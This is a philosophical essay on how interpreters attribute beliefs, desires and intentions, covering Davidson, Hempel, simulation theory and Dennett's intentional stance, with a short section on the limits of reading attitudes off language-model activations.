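# Interpreting Another Mind: The Intentional Stance and the Limits of Self-Knowledge

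## What an interpreter has to work out

To interpret a mind is to work out what someone believes, wants and means from what they do, what they say and, when it can be observed, what goes on inside them. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Philosophers have long argued about how it is possible and what it can establish, and psychologists have tested how well people do it, even with their own minds. Since computer systems began to hold conversations, researchers have tried to interpret them too.

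A woman leaves her office for a coffee, walks past the café on the corner, and goes on for ten minutes to another one. A colleague who sees this from the window might suppose that she wants a cardamom bun and believes that only the distant café sells them. That would explain the walk, but the explanation needs both the desire and the belief. The belief alone would give her no reason to go anywhere, and the desire alone would give her no reason to choose one café over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the textbook example, in which someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that the umbrella will keep the water off and does not want to get wet.

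The colleague has one observation, the walk, and two unknowns, what she wants and what she believes. The walk fits the story about buns, but it fits just as well if she would be happy with any coffee and thinks the corner café is shut, or if she wants to avoid somebody she thinks works there. A strong craving for buns with a faint hope of finding them could also produce the same walk as a mild craving with near certainty. This trade-off can be expressed exactly in numbers. Her belief about the buns can explain why she went even if it is false, for example because the distant café stopped baking last week.

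Researchers can vary what people believe independently of what is true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe a design from placebo research in which some smokers get cigarettes with nicotine and others get cigarettes without it. The experimenters tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. Comparing the four groups shows how much of the effect comes from nicotine and how much from what the smokers believe they are smoking. Gu and colleagues (2015) found that the belief affected cravings more than the nicotine did.

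### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief, as the term is used here, is the state of taking something to be true, which need not involve conviction or reflection. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe the usual way of distinguishing beliefs from other states, by their causes and effects: evidence typically produces them, they serve as premises in reasoning, and they lead a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the beliefs were true. At any given moment, a person is not thinking about most of her beliefs. The woman believes that the distant café is open at this hour and that she has time to get back, though she may have thought about neither on the way. An interpreter who credits her with the belief about the buns implicitly credits her with these beliefs too.

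Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would imply that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, since she is disposed to act in ways that bring stuttering about. Even with it, the theory has trouble with an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which a tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and out of nerves serves that way. She has the disposition, but surely she doesn't desire to double-fault. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to what seems good, to the direction of attention or to the way a creature learns from reward.

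The leading definition of desire contains the word "believes". Defining a belief by the behaviour it produces has the same problem, because people who share a belief behave differently if they want different things. Roderick Chisholm made this objection in 1957 against philosophers who hoped to reduce belief to outward behaviour. An interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and desires together, adjusting each to fit the other.

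Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call "direction of fit". PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* defines beliefs as having the function of representing the world accurately, and desires as having the function of getting the world to match them. If there are no buns in the distant café, the woman's belief was mistaken and she ought to drop it, but her desire is merely unsatisfied.

An intention adds commitment. She may want a bun and also want to save money, and neither desire settles what she will do. An intention to buy the bun does settle it, at least until she changes her mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson at first tried to explain intention without treating it as a separate state. In 1963 he argued that acting with an intention is just acting because one favours a certain kind of action and believes that the action is of that kind. He later gave this up, as the Stanford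 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts, because people intend things they have not begun to do. A reviewer can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for the belief and the desire to explain. Ordinary speakers also distinguish wanting from intending. Malle and Knobe (2001) give the example of Lisa, who wonders whether her partner only wishes to propose to her or has decided to.

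Belief, desire and intention are all propositional attitudes: mental states directed at a content that a sentence can state. The general form has a place for the person, a place for the attitude and a place for the content. The woman believes that the distant café has buns, her colleague doubts that it has, and the café's owner hopes so. The content is the same each time. An interpreter can go wrong about either part, by picking the wrong content or by taking a hope for a belief. (Some philosophers doubt that intention quite fits the form, since what one intends is usually to do something, but the label is standard.)

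Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. On the usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), this requires at least the ability to attribute attitudes, attribute their contents and grasp how the attitudes bear on one another. Whether people do this by applying a theory of the mind is disputed. Simulation theorists, the main opponents of that idea, deny that the core of the ability rests on a theory. More radically, eliminativists such as Paul Churchland think a mature neuroscience may abandon beliefs and desires altogether, as chemistry abandoned phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released. Until that happens, courts, doctors and colleagues have no other working method for explaining why somebody did something.

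### Other minds

A sceptic will object that all this assumes other beings have minds. The traditional problem of other minds is how anyone can know that they do, given that we seem to know most of our own thoughts and feelings directly and everyone else's only through their behaviour. In 1865 John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that since other people have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings, they have feelings too. Critics replied that this generalises from a single case and that nobody could check the conclusion. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, went further and denied that we learn what thoughts and feelings are from our own case. Many philosophers now prefer to argue that minds are the best explanation of what people do, much as electrons are the best explanation of certain measurements. Alternatives, such as God working everyone else like puppets, are far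 less plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out these replies and Anita Avramides's distinction between a "thick" doubt about whether others have minds and a "thin" doubt about what a particular person is thinking or feeling.

The colleague at the window has only the thin doubt. Completely refuting the sceptic would not help him decide between the buns and the shut café, and interpretation is about decisions of this kind.

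Which attitudes someone has is also a separate question from whether they have conscious experience, that is, whether being them feels like anything. Even in dreamless sleep, the woman still believes that Paris is in France. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes an account on which a state is a desire because of the role it plays, alongside belief, in producing action, and no particular feeling is required. Galen Strawson disagrees, holding that nothing counts as a desire for anything, or a belief about anything, without consciousness. If he is right, showing that a creature has beliefs would also show that it is conscious.

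David Chalmers has proposed setting that dispute aside by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has these if crediting it with the corresponding beliefs and desires makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict more of it, whether or not it is conscious. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, finds such explanations hollow because they use the vocabulary of psychology but leave out the psychology itself. This complaint has some force for anybody who wants to know what a system is like inside, but less for an interpreter who wants to know what it will do next and why. Interpretation concerns attitudes, and it can achieve a lot without settling whether the system has experiences.

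### Three sources of evidence

Interpreters rely mostly on behaviour, including speech, which is public and accumulates over time. If the woman walks past the corner café again tomorrow, when its door is open and there is a queue inside, the idea that she thought it was shut looks much weaker. But some attitudes hardly show in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief mentions a recently paralysed person, who can no longer act on what she believes, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. It also mentions an American homebody whose belief that there is at least one church in Nice may never affect anything he does.

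The colleague could also just ask. A self-report, such as "I came for the buns", is what a subject says about its own states, reasons or ways of choosing. Merely ordering a bun is not a self-report. Asking can settle in a few seconds what weeks of watching might not, and the woman seems to be in a better position than he is, since she does not normally have to watch herself to find out what she wants. Still, she may lie, give the polite answer, or be sincerely mistaken about her own reasons, and it takes experiments to find out how often people are mistaken in this way. The colleague also has to interpret her answer. To take "the other place was shut" as evidence of what she believed, he must already know what the words mean and judge that she is being honest with him.

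An interpreter can also examine internal workings, which in a person means the brain. An investigator might hope to find attitudes there that never show in behaviour, such as the silent Muscovite's opinion of the purges. But a pattern of brain activity doesn't by itself reveal which attitude it goes with. To learn which pattern goes with believing that a café is shut, a researcher first needs occasions when somebody believes it, and has to identify them from behaviour or a self-report. Internal evidence can correct an existing interpretation, but it is hard to see how it could supply the first one.

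### What a language model is

The internal evidence about a human subject is also coarse. By contrast, researchers with access to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can record every intermediate step of its computation, alter a step, and ask it the same question again as often as they like.

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain how language models work in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A language model is an artificial neural network, made up of a very large number of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. In its basic training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error. Developers repeat this over a body of text that often contains trillions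 of words. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text so far and starts again with the longer text.

The internal activations are the numbers that the network computes as it turns the text it receives into a prediction. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, and every layer revises that list using the other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect what "it" refers to in that sentence. The activations differ for every text, while in ordinary use the weights stay the same between conversations.

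Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights. Before fine-tuning, a model only continues text. Developers fine-tune it on sample questions and answers until it replies like an assistant, and then again to favour the kinds of replies human raters preferred. Many recent models also undergo reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on problems that take several steps of reasoning. A model's statements about itself may therefore reflect what its developers trained it to produce.

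The other two sources, test performance and activations, also need care. A model can pass a test because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training text, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as provisional evidence, which further findings may overturn. Reading information off the activations shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number, which a model needs to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". The model then got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

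A belief is very different from grammatical number. In a passage DeVita quotes, Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and an investigator who can detect only the concepts will not know which. Even knowing the full sentence would not be enough, because the system might hold it as a goal, a belief or a supposition, with very different results.

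## Whether people can be understood as physical objects are

The colleague at the window explained the woman's walk by what she wanted and believed. A physiologist could explain the same walk by nerve signals and muscle contractions, and a physicist could in principle explain it by the forces acting on her body. Philosophers have disputed since the nineteenth century whether the colleague is doing roughly what the other two do, but less precisely, or a different kind of thing. The answer affects how an interpreter should check an interpretation and how much of the interpreter's work a complete science of the brain could replace.

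### Understanding from the agent's point of view

In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey argued that we explain nature but understand mental life. A scientist who studies falling stones observes a series of events and has to infer how they are connected. Dilthey thought we experience the connections in our own mental lives directly, as when a fear grows into a decision to leave. Historians can therefore draw on their own experience to relive what moved a letter's writer, while chemists cannot study a compound this way. This approach became known as *Verstehen*, the German word for "understanding".

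The sociologist Max Weber gave this view a more cautious form. Anyone who watches a man swinging an axe can see that he is chopping wood, but not necessarily why. His movements may be the same whether he is earning a wage, filling his own woodshed, exercising or working off a rage. Weber held that social science has to grasp action through the meaning it has for the person acting. But he thought an interpretation that made sense was still only a plausible hypothesis, which researchers had to check against the actual course of events.

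The agent's point of view also partly determines what the action is. Someone can repay a debt by handing over coins or by pressing a button on a phone, which have little in common physically. Conversely, someone who raises an arm may be greeting a friend or swatting a fly. A science that classified events only by their physical features would have no category for repaying a debt, so it could hardly have a law about it.

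### Hempel's case for laws

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel rejected the division in 1942. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) summarises his view that every scientific explanation, in history as much as in physics, derives the event from general laws and particular facts. Historians rarely state laws, and Hempel thought they mostly offer "explanation sketches", outlines that further research would have to fill in.

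Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, illustrated the structure with a thermometer. When somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops a little and then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, giving the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The facts about the thermometer and the water, together with the laws of heat conduction and expansion, logically imply what the column did. Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises of an explanation to entail the event, to include a law that the derivation needs, to be testable and to be true. Anyone who had such premises before the event could have used them to predict it.

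Hempel and Oppenheim saw no reason to treat motives differently from physical causes. A person acts because she desires a goal and has a belief about how to reach it, and she has both the desire and the belief before she acts. The goal itself lies in the future and may never be reached, so it can't be the cause. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but physicists can't see the electric charges that make two metal spheres attract each other either, and they establish by indirect tests that the charges are there. Hempel and Oppenheim worried more about how easy it is to invent a motive once the action is over. They held that a motive explains an action only if it is supported by evidence that could have gone against it, and if general laws connect such motives with such actions.

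Empathy therefore has a useful but modest role. A historian who imagines herself in a general's position may think of a good hypothesis about why he retreated, but she then has to test it like any other. Empathy is also not necessary for explanation. Hempel pointed out that a historian might be unable to empathize with a paranoid ruler and still explain his actions using the psychology of paranoia.

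Hempel is surely right about testing, and Weber had said much the same. The demand for laws is harder to meet, as one of Hempel and Oppenheim's own examples shows. In the autumn of 1946, cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers reported that a large speculator had begun to sell because he feared he held too much cotton, and that smaller speculators had then panicked and followed him. This explanation requires laws about how people behave when they want to protect their money. Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that nobody could yet state these laws precisely, but they thought research might close the gap.

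### Davidson's argument that no strict laws link mind and body

Donald Davidson agreed with Hempel that reasons are causes, but he thought that no amount of research would supply exceptionless laws about them. His 1963 argument that reasons are causes starts from the fact that people often have more reasons for an action than they act on. Suppose a woman moves her hand when she would like to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. Any of these desires would make sense of the movement, but she may have moved because of only one. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* lists several philosophers who deny that reasons explain actions by causing them. These philosophers need another account of what makes one desire, and not the others, the reason she moved.

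Seven years later Davidson, in *Mental Events*, set out three principles that seem to contradict one another:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, his perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to bring about the sinking.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two of them. A strict law has no exceptions, because it already takes account of everything that could interfere. It may still give only a probability, so quantum physics does not refute the principle.
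3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

If a decision caused a torpedo to leave its tube, the second principle requires a strict law, and one would expect that law to be about decisions. But under the third principle, there is no such law. Davidson answers that one event causes another however people describe them, but a law applies to events only as described in a certain vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of ice that makes a car skid. No strict law connects ice on roads with skidding, since plenty of cars cross ice safely. If a strict law covers the accident, it doesn't mention roads or cars. In the same way, a law could cover the decision and the torpedo without mentioning decisions.

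The third principle needs its own argument, and Davidson starts from the kind of difficulty Chisholm had raised against defining beliefs by behaviour. If a man says "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, this shows belief only if he understands English, takes the sounds he heard as a question and means his own sound as a reply. Any repair to the definition brings in more mental states.

Davidson then compares attributing beliefs with measuring length. Assigning lengths makes sense only if "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we might suspect the test or decide that the rods were not rigid. We could not just record the result, because no set of numbers would fit it. Similarly, attributing beliefs and desires to a person makes sense only if the person's attitudes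 largely fit together rationally. As evidence comes in, we have to keep adjusting the whole set so that the person continues to make sense. Physics has no corresponding condition, because standards of rationality don't apply to physical objects. Davidson concludes that no strict law can tie a belief to a brain state, because such a law would require us to attribute the belief whenever that state occurred, however badly it fitted everything else the person thought and did.

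Davidson used the three principles together to argue that mental events are physical. A decision that causes something physical must fall under a strict law. That law can't describe the decision in mental terms, and strict laws can be expected only in physics, so the decision must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because all events are physical on this view, and anomalous because no strict laws govern mental events as such. Earlier philosophers had expected to identify mental events with brain events by discovering laws that correlated the two, but Davidson derived the identity from the absence of such laws. The identity holds only between particular events, so two people's decisions to buy a bun would each be physical events but need not be of the same physical kind.

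### Where the argument is weakest

Critics object that the second principle is an assumption and that nobody can give an example of a strict law. For an interpreter, however, the step from rationality to the absence of laws matters more, and Davidson himself admitted that he had no proof of it. The fact that attitudes come in interdependent sets does not establish this step, because measurements of length are interdependent too, and physics has laws about length.

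Several philosophers have tried to strengthen the step. Jaegwon Kim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, starts from the assumption that strict laws connect brain states with beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that the lights are off and that, if they are off, the café is shut. A physical law might then explain why the brain states underlying these two beliefs lead to the one underlying her belief that the café is shut. But physical laws could have been different, so it would be an accident of nature that she draws this conclusion. Davidson thinks it is no accident, because we would hardly credit someone with the first two beliefs if she showed no sign of the third. To preserve this, Kim argues, we have to give up the laws connecting brain states with beliefs.

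Kim's argument now relies on a rule about which beliefs people have when they have certain others. If the rule has no exceptions, it is a strict law of the mind, and Davidson says there are no such laws. If it has exceptions, as the lapses of tired and distracted people suggest, much of the conflict with physics disappears. John McDowell appeals to a broader idea of rationality that nobody could write down completely. But that idea concerns how people ought to think, and a psychological law would only have to state how they do think.

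Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, questions Davidson's starting point. Davidson works out what an interpreter would have to assume to succeed, and then draws conclusions about what beliefs are. This works only if beliefs are the sort of thing an interpreter could in principle always find. Someone who thinks of beliefs as internal states could agree that interpreters have to assume a good deal of rationality and still doubt that the states themselves must fit that assumption. Ellis claims that nothing in Davidson's writings supports his view of belief, not that the view is false.

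The argument therefore establishes less than Davidson wanted. It shows that we use standards of rationality to identify people's attitudes, and so also to match those attitudes with brain patterns in a laboratory. This is a reason to expect that such correlations will need correcting, but it does not prove that they could never become exact.

### Whether reasons do any work

One can also accept the argument but object to its result. If each decision is a physical event and physics fully explains what it causes, it seems to make no difference that the event was a decision. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The glass would have broken even if her words had meant something else or nothing at all. The worry is that the content of our reasons likewise makes no difference to our movements, a view philosophers call epiphenomenalism. Kim pressed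 this worry by arguing that if the physical features of an event are sufficient for its effect, there is nothing left for its mental features to explain.

Davidson replied in 1993 that the objection misunderstands causation, because only events cause other events, and their features, whether mental or not, cause nothing. This answers the objection as worded, but critics can still ask which features of an event explain its effect, and the soprano's words evidently don't explain the effect in her case.

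Davidson also appealed to supervenience, the claim that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically. If the woman had wanted something else, her brain would have been in a different state, and that state might have had different effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reverses the dependence, because the physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one. Supervenience also seems to bring back strict laws, since any physically identical event would have to involve the same desire. Davidson suggested that the connections hold only when other things are equal, but it is unclear whether that is strong enough to answer his critics.

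His more persuasive reply is that the two explanations answer different questions. Physics may explain why the hand went up and down, but not why she waved, because a description of nerves and muscles does not mention waving. To understand the wave, we need to know that she wanted to greet her friend. We can also rely on rough generalisations about people who want to greet their friends, and Davidson never denied this. *An Idle Threat* (Raymont, 1999) also rejects the claim that views like Davidson's lead to epiphenomenalism. Whether being useful for explanation in this way amounts to having a causal role is still disputed. Either way, an interpreter can rely on what the woman wants, since it is often enough to predict what she will do if the friend turns out to be a stranger.

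### How people understand each other in practice

Hempel and Dilthey disagreed about how people should explain one another. Psychologists and philosophers have also asked how people actually do it, and the two main answers divide along similar lines. According to theory-theory, we apply a largely tacit theory of how minds work, much as we use tacit knowledge of how objects move to catch a ball. Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986, says that we use our own minds as models. A chess player who wonders what her opponent will do imagines having his pieces and his aims, decides what to play, and attributes that decision to him. She doesn't need a theory of how people reach decisions, just as an engineer testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel doesn't need a complete theory of turbulence.

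The two accounts predict different mistakes. If people understand others by applying a theory, they should make mistakes where the theory is false or incomplete, and their own knowledge and feelings should matter little. If they simulate others, they have to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation, and when they fail to, they will expect others to know things that only they themselves know.

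Elizabeth Newton tested a case of this kind for her doctoral dissertation at Stanford in 1990. She gave some participants a list of 25 well-known songs and asked them to tap the rhythm of one on a table while a listener tried to name it. Before the listener answered, the tapper estimated the chance that the listener would get it right. Tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised three out of 120, or 2.5 per cent.

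Tappers typically hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while the listener hears only knocks. Simulation theory explains the error by saying that the tapper imagines being the listener but fails to ignore the tune. A theory-theorist can answer that the tappers had a false belief about how recognisable rhythms are. The result shows how badly people can misjudge what others know, but not which mechanism causes the error.

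Other evidence seems to favour theory-theory. In 1975 Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar tickets in a football lottery. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When later asked to sell their tickets, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that people who only hear about the experiment do not expect this difference. If they were simulating, they ought to predict it, because their own decisions would show the same pattern. Simulation theorists replied that imagining a lottery from a short description may leave out whatever produces the effect, and Anton Kühberger and colleagues later had trouble reproducing the effect. Many researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation. It is hard to see how anyone could simulate a stranger without some general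 knowledge of what to imagine, or hold a theory detailed enough to replace imagination.

### Participants and objects of management

The dispute so far has been about how to explain people, but in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways we treat each other. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me reason to resent him. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, which are responses to the goodwill or ill will people show us. They belong to the participant attitude, which we normally take towards people we deal with. In the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take it towards people who are severely deranged, and sometimes towards anyone, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement.

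The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* connects this with the objection to Davidson: if our deliberations and decisions did not cause what we do, we would have to abandon the reactive attitudes. Strawson doubted that any theory could make us give them up for good. Strawson's contrast also doesn't match the one between reasons and physical causes. A fraudster may follow his victim's beliefs and desires closely in order to manage her. Someone who learns that his friend snapped at him because she had not slept has a partly physical explanation, and he can still treat her as a friend.

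An interpreter can therefore use both kinds of explanation without settling the metaphysics. The colleague at the window may guess that the woman wanted a bun by imagining himself in her place, but he should remember that he knows things she may not, such as which café is open. His explanation is a claim about what caused her walk, so he can test it by seeing where she goes once the corner café starts selling buns. If she still walks past, no law determines which of his assumptions he should give up. As Davidson said, he has to reconsider what she wants, what she has noticed and how the rest of her behaviour fits. The physiologist's account could still be right, but using it to predict where she will have coffee tomorrow would be slow. Daniel Dennett based the choice between physical explanations and explanations by belief and desire on this kind of practical success.

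## Predicting by what it would be rational to do

A person can predict a chess computer's next move in three ways, which *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance.

To take the physical stance, she starts from what the machine is made of and the laws of nature. She measures the electrical charges in its circuits and calculates how they will change, to predict which lights will come on in the display. Quantum randomness aside, this should work for any object in any condition, including a computer that somebody has dropped. But she could never take all the measurements, let alone finish the calculation before the game ended.

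The design stance ignores what a machine is made of and assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do. Someone with a copy of a chess computer's program can work out its next move without knowing what the chips contain. This is far less work than predicting the move from the machine's physics, though still a great deal if the program compares millions of positions. The design stance fails when the machine breaks down. We can predict from an alarm clock's design when it will ring, but not what it will do if it is filled with liquid helium.

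From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She assumes that it knows the rules and the position and wants to win, and then she looks for the best move. She needs only a board and a fair understanding of chess. Most positions allow many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so she can rule out most of the others even if she can't pick one. The intentional stance also fails more easily than the other two, because its predictions go wrong if a chip is broken or if the program works perfectly but plays badly. When the stances disagree, the physical prediction takes precedence over the design prediction, which takes precedence over the intentional one.

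In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a chess computer inside the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how much calculation the intentional stance can save. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together in steps. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step. A cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, so anyone who applies it will predict every cell perfectly.

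Some arrangements of cells crawl across the grid or destroy others, and with enough of them one could build a computer that plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that such a machine, if it could also copy itself, would take about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Predicting one chess move from the rule would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew which arrangements stood for which moves could instead work out what White ought to play. Her prediction could fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and wreck it.

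### The strategy as a procedure

Nobody has a copy of a person's program, but Dennett argues that we predict each other all the time from the intentional stance. In his account, we first decide to treat the person as a rational agent. We then work out what she ought to believe, given her situation, and what she ought to want. Finally, we predict that she will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

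We attribute to a person every true belief that her experience has made available and that matters to her interests. A woman who has worked opposite the corner café for two years knows where it is and roughly when it opens. She probably doesn't know how many chairs it has, although she has seen them all. We rely on this rule so heavily that we hardly believe a man who watches someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded.

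The rule slightly overestimates how much people believe, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. If the woman wrongly thinks that the distant café has buns today, perhaps a friend told her so. She is then right that the friend said it and that the friend is usually reliable. Dennett concludes that most of anyone's beliefs are true. He guesses that his rule covers more than nine in ten of them, though he doubts that anyone could count beliefs.

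When we attribute desires to someone, we begin with those that need no further reason, such as desires for food, comfort, entertainment and the avoidance of pain. We then add desires for whatever she believes is good for her or is the best means to something else she wants. If we attribute to her a desire to harm herself, we have to explain how she came to have it, as we would with a false belief.

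Speech lets us attribute beliefs and desires much more exactly. Dennett imagines a diner who asks for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could have discovered that desire by watching him. But speech can also make a desire look more exact than it was. If a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, any number she gives will be more precise than what she wanted. Dennett thinks this misleads people into picturing beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head.

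We begin by assuming perfect rationality and lower the estimate as the evidence requires. How irrational people can be before the method fails is a separate problem.

This procedure partly solves the problem of the colleague at the window, who had to infer both a belief and a desire from one walk. He can now estimate both from the woman's circumstances before she sets out, and use the walk to check his estimates. The procedure works best for beliefs and desires that anyone in her place would have. He will miss a private reason, such as wanting to avoid somebody at the corner café, until she does or says something that reveals it.

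The predictions are coarse. We can't forecast a politician's exact words, but we may be confident he will side with the unions against his party. Dennett counts this as a strength, because predictions that ignore detail can be strung together. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we know the President would consult the Cabinet and suspend him, reporters would write about it, and readers would send letters to the editors, even though nothing like it has happened before. No imaginable extension of physics or biology could predict that chain of events.

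### What the Martians miss

Dennett also uses this method to say what a believer is. He holds that if the method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs, and they are the ones that the most predictive interpretation gives it. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to be a system best interpreted as having it. Its main rival is representationalism, which holds that to have a belief or desire is to have an internal state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. On this view, whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is a fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus.

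The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Dennett makes belief depend on the observer. Suppose Martians arrive who can predict everything we do from the movements of particles, even the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, just as a good engineer does not need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. It seems to follow that we are believers only to observers as limited as ourselves.

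Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. Martians who fail to see this have missed a real pattern.

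The Martians could repeat the calculation with a different finger and see that the market does not change. But to say in general which changes make no difference, they would need the category of ordering shares, and physics has no such category, just as it has none for repaying a debt. So the Martians can predict every event and still lack the generalisation.

Dennett then sets a Martian against a human in a guessing contest. They hear Mrs Gardner answer her telephone, repeat that her husband is coming home early with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating what happens at every junction, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. Dennett admits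 that the story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with a human already credits him with beliefs and a wish to win. He concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, or towards anyone they hope to learn from.

### Stripes in 900 dots

This reply depends on the patterns being real, and people can see patterns that aren't there, as they do in tea leaves. In 1991 Dennett proposed a test, using a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares with white gaps between them. He printed six versions with different amounts of random error, and the squares were invisible in the version with the most.

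One way to send such a picture is to list the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, one bit (a single yes-or-no answer) per dot. This works equally well for any picture, however disordered. Another way is to describe the stripes and then list the dots that break the rule. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description is much shorter than the series itself.

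Dennett gives no figures for the savings, but a standard formula from Claude Shannon's theory of information supplies them. If each dot has a chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the least it can cost on average to say whether a dot is wrong is

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits.

At 1 per cent noise, a wrong dot carries log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, of information, and a right one carries only 0.0145 bits. Weighting these by how often they occur gives an average of 0.0808 bits per dot, or about 73 bits for the whole picture. The table compares this minimum with a list of the wrong dots, which needs ten bits to identify each one.

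| Dots wrong | Average number wrong | Plain list | Least possible | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits | 827 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits | 478 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits | 170 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | none |

Describing the stripes themselves takes a few more bits in each case. At 50 per cent noise, knowing about the stripes doesn't help predict any dot, so mentioning them only makes the description longer. At 25 per cent, the plain list is much longer than the original picture, but a cleverer code still saves 170 bits, so the stripes count as real. People can indeed see the stripes in Dennett's pictures at that noise level. Someone who used them to predict each dot would be right three times out of four.

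The argument for beliefs is that they summarise behaviour as the stripes summarise the dots. A record of the woman's position at every minute of a year would be enormous. "She likes cardamom buns and thinks that only the distant café sells them" replaces a good part of it, with exceptions for holidays and illness, and also lets us predict what she will do next week. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use to describe real forces even though nobody will find one by cutting an object open. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in people's lives, but Dennett says that people have made money only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

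Nobody has measured the savings for a person's beliefs, so this is an analogy, not a proof. A short description also isn't enough to show that beliefs are present, because the drips of a leaking tap have one too. For Dennett, the description has to be in terms of beliefs and desires and do better than the simpler ones available.

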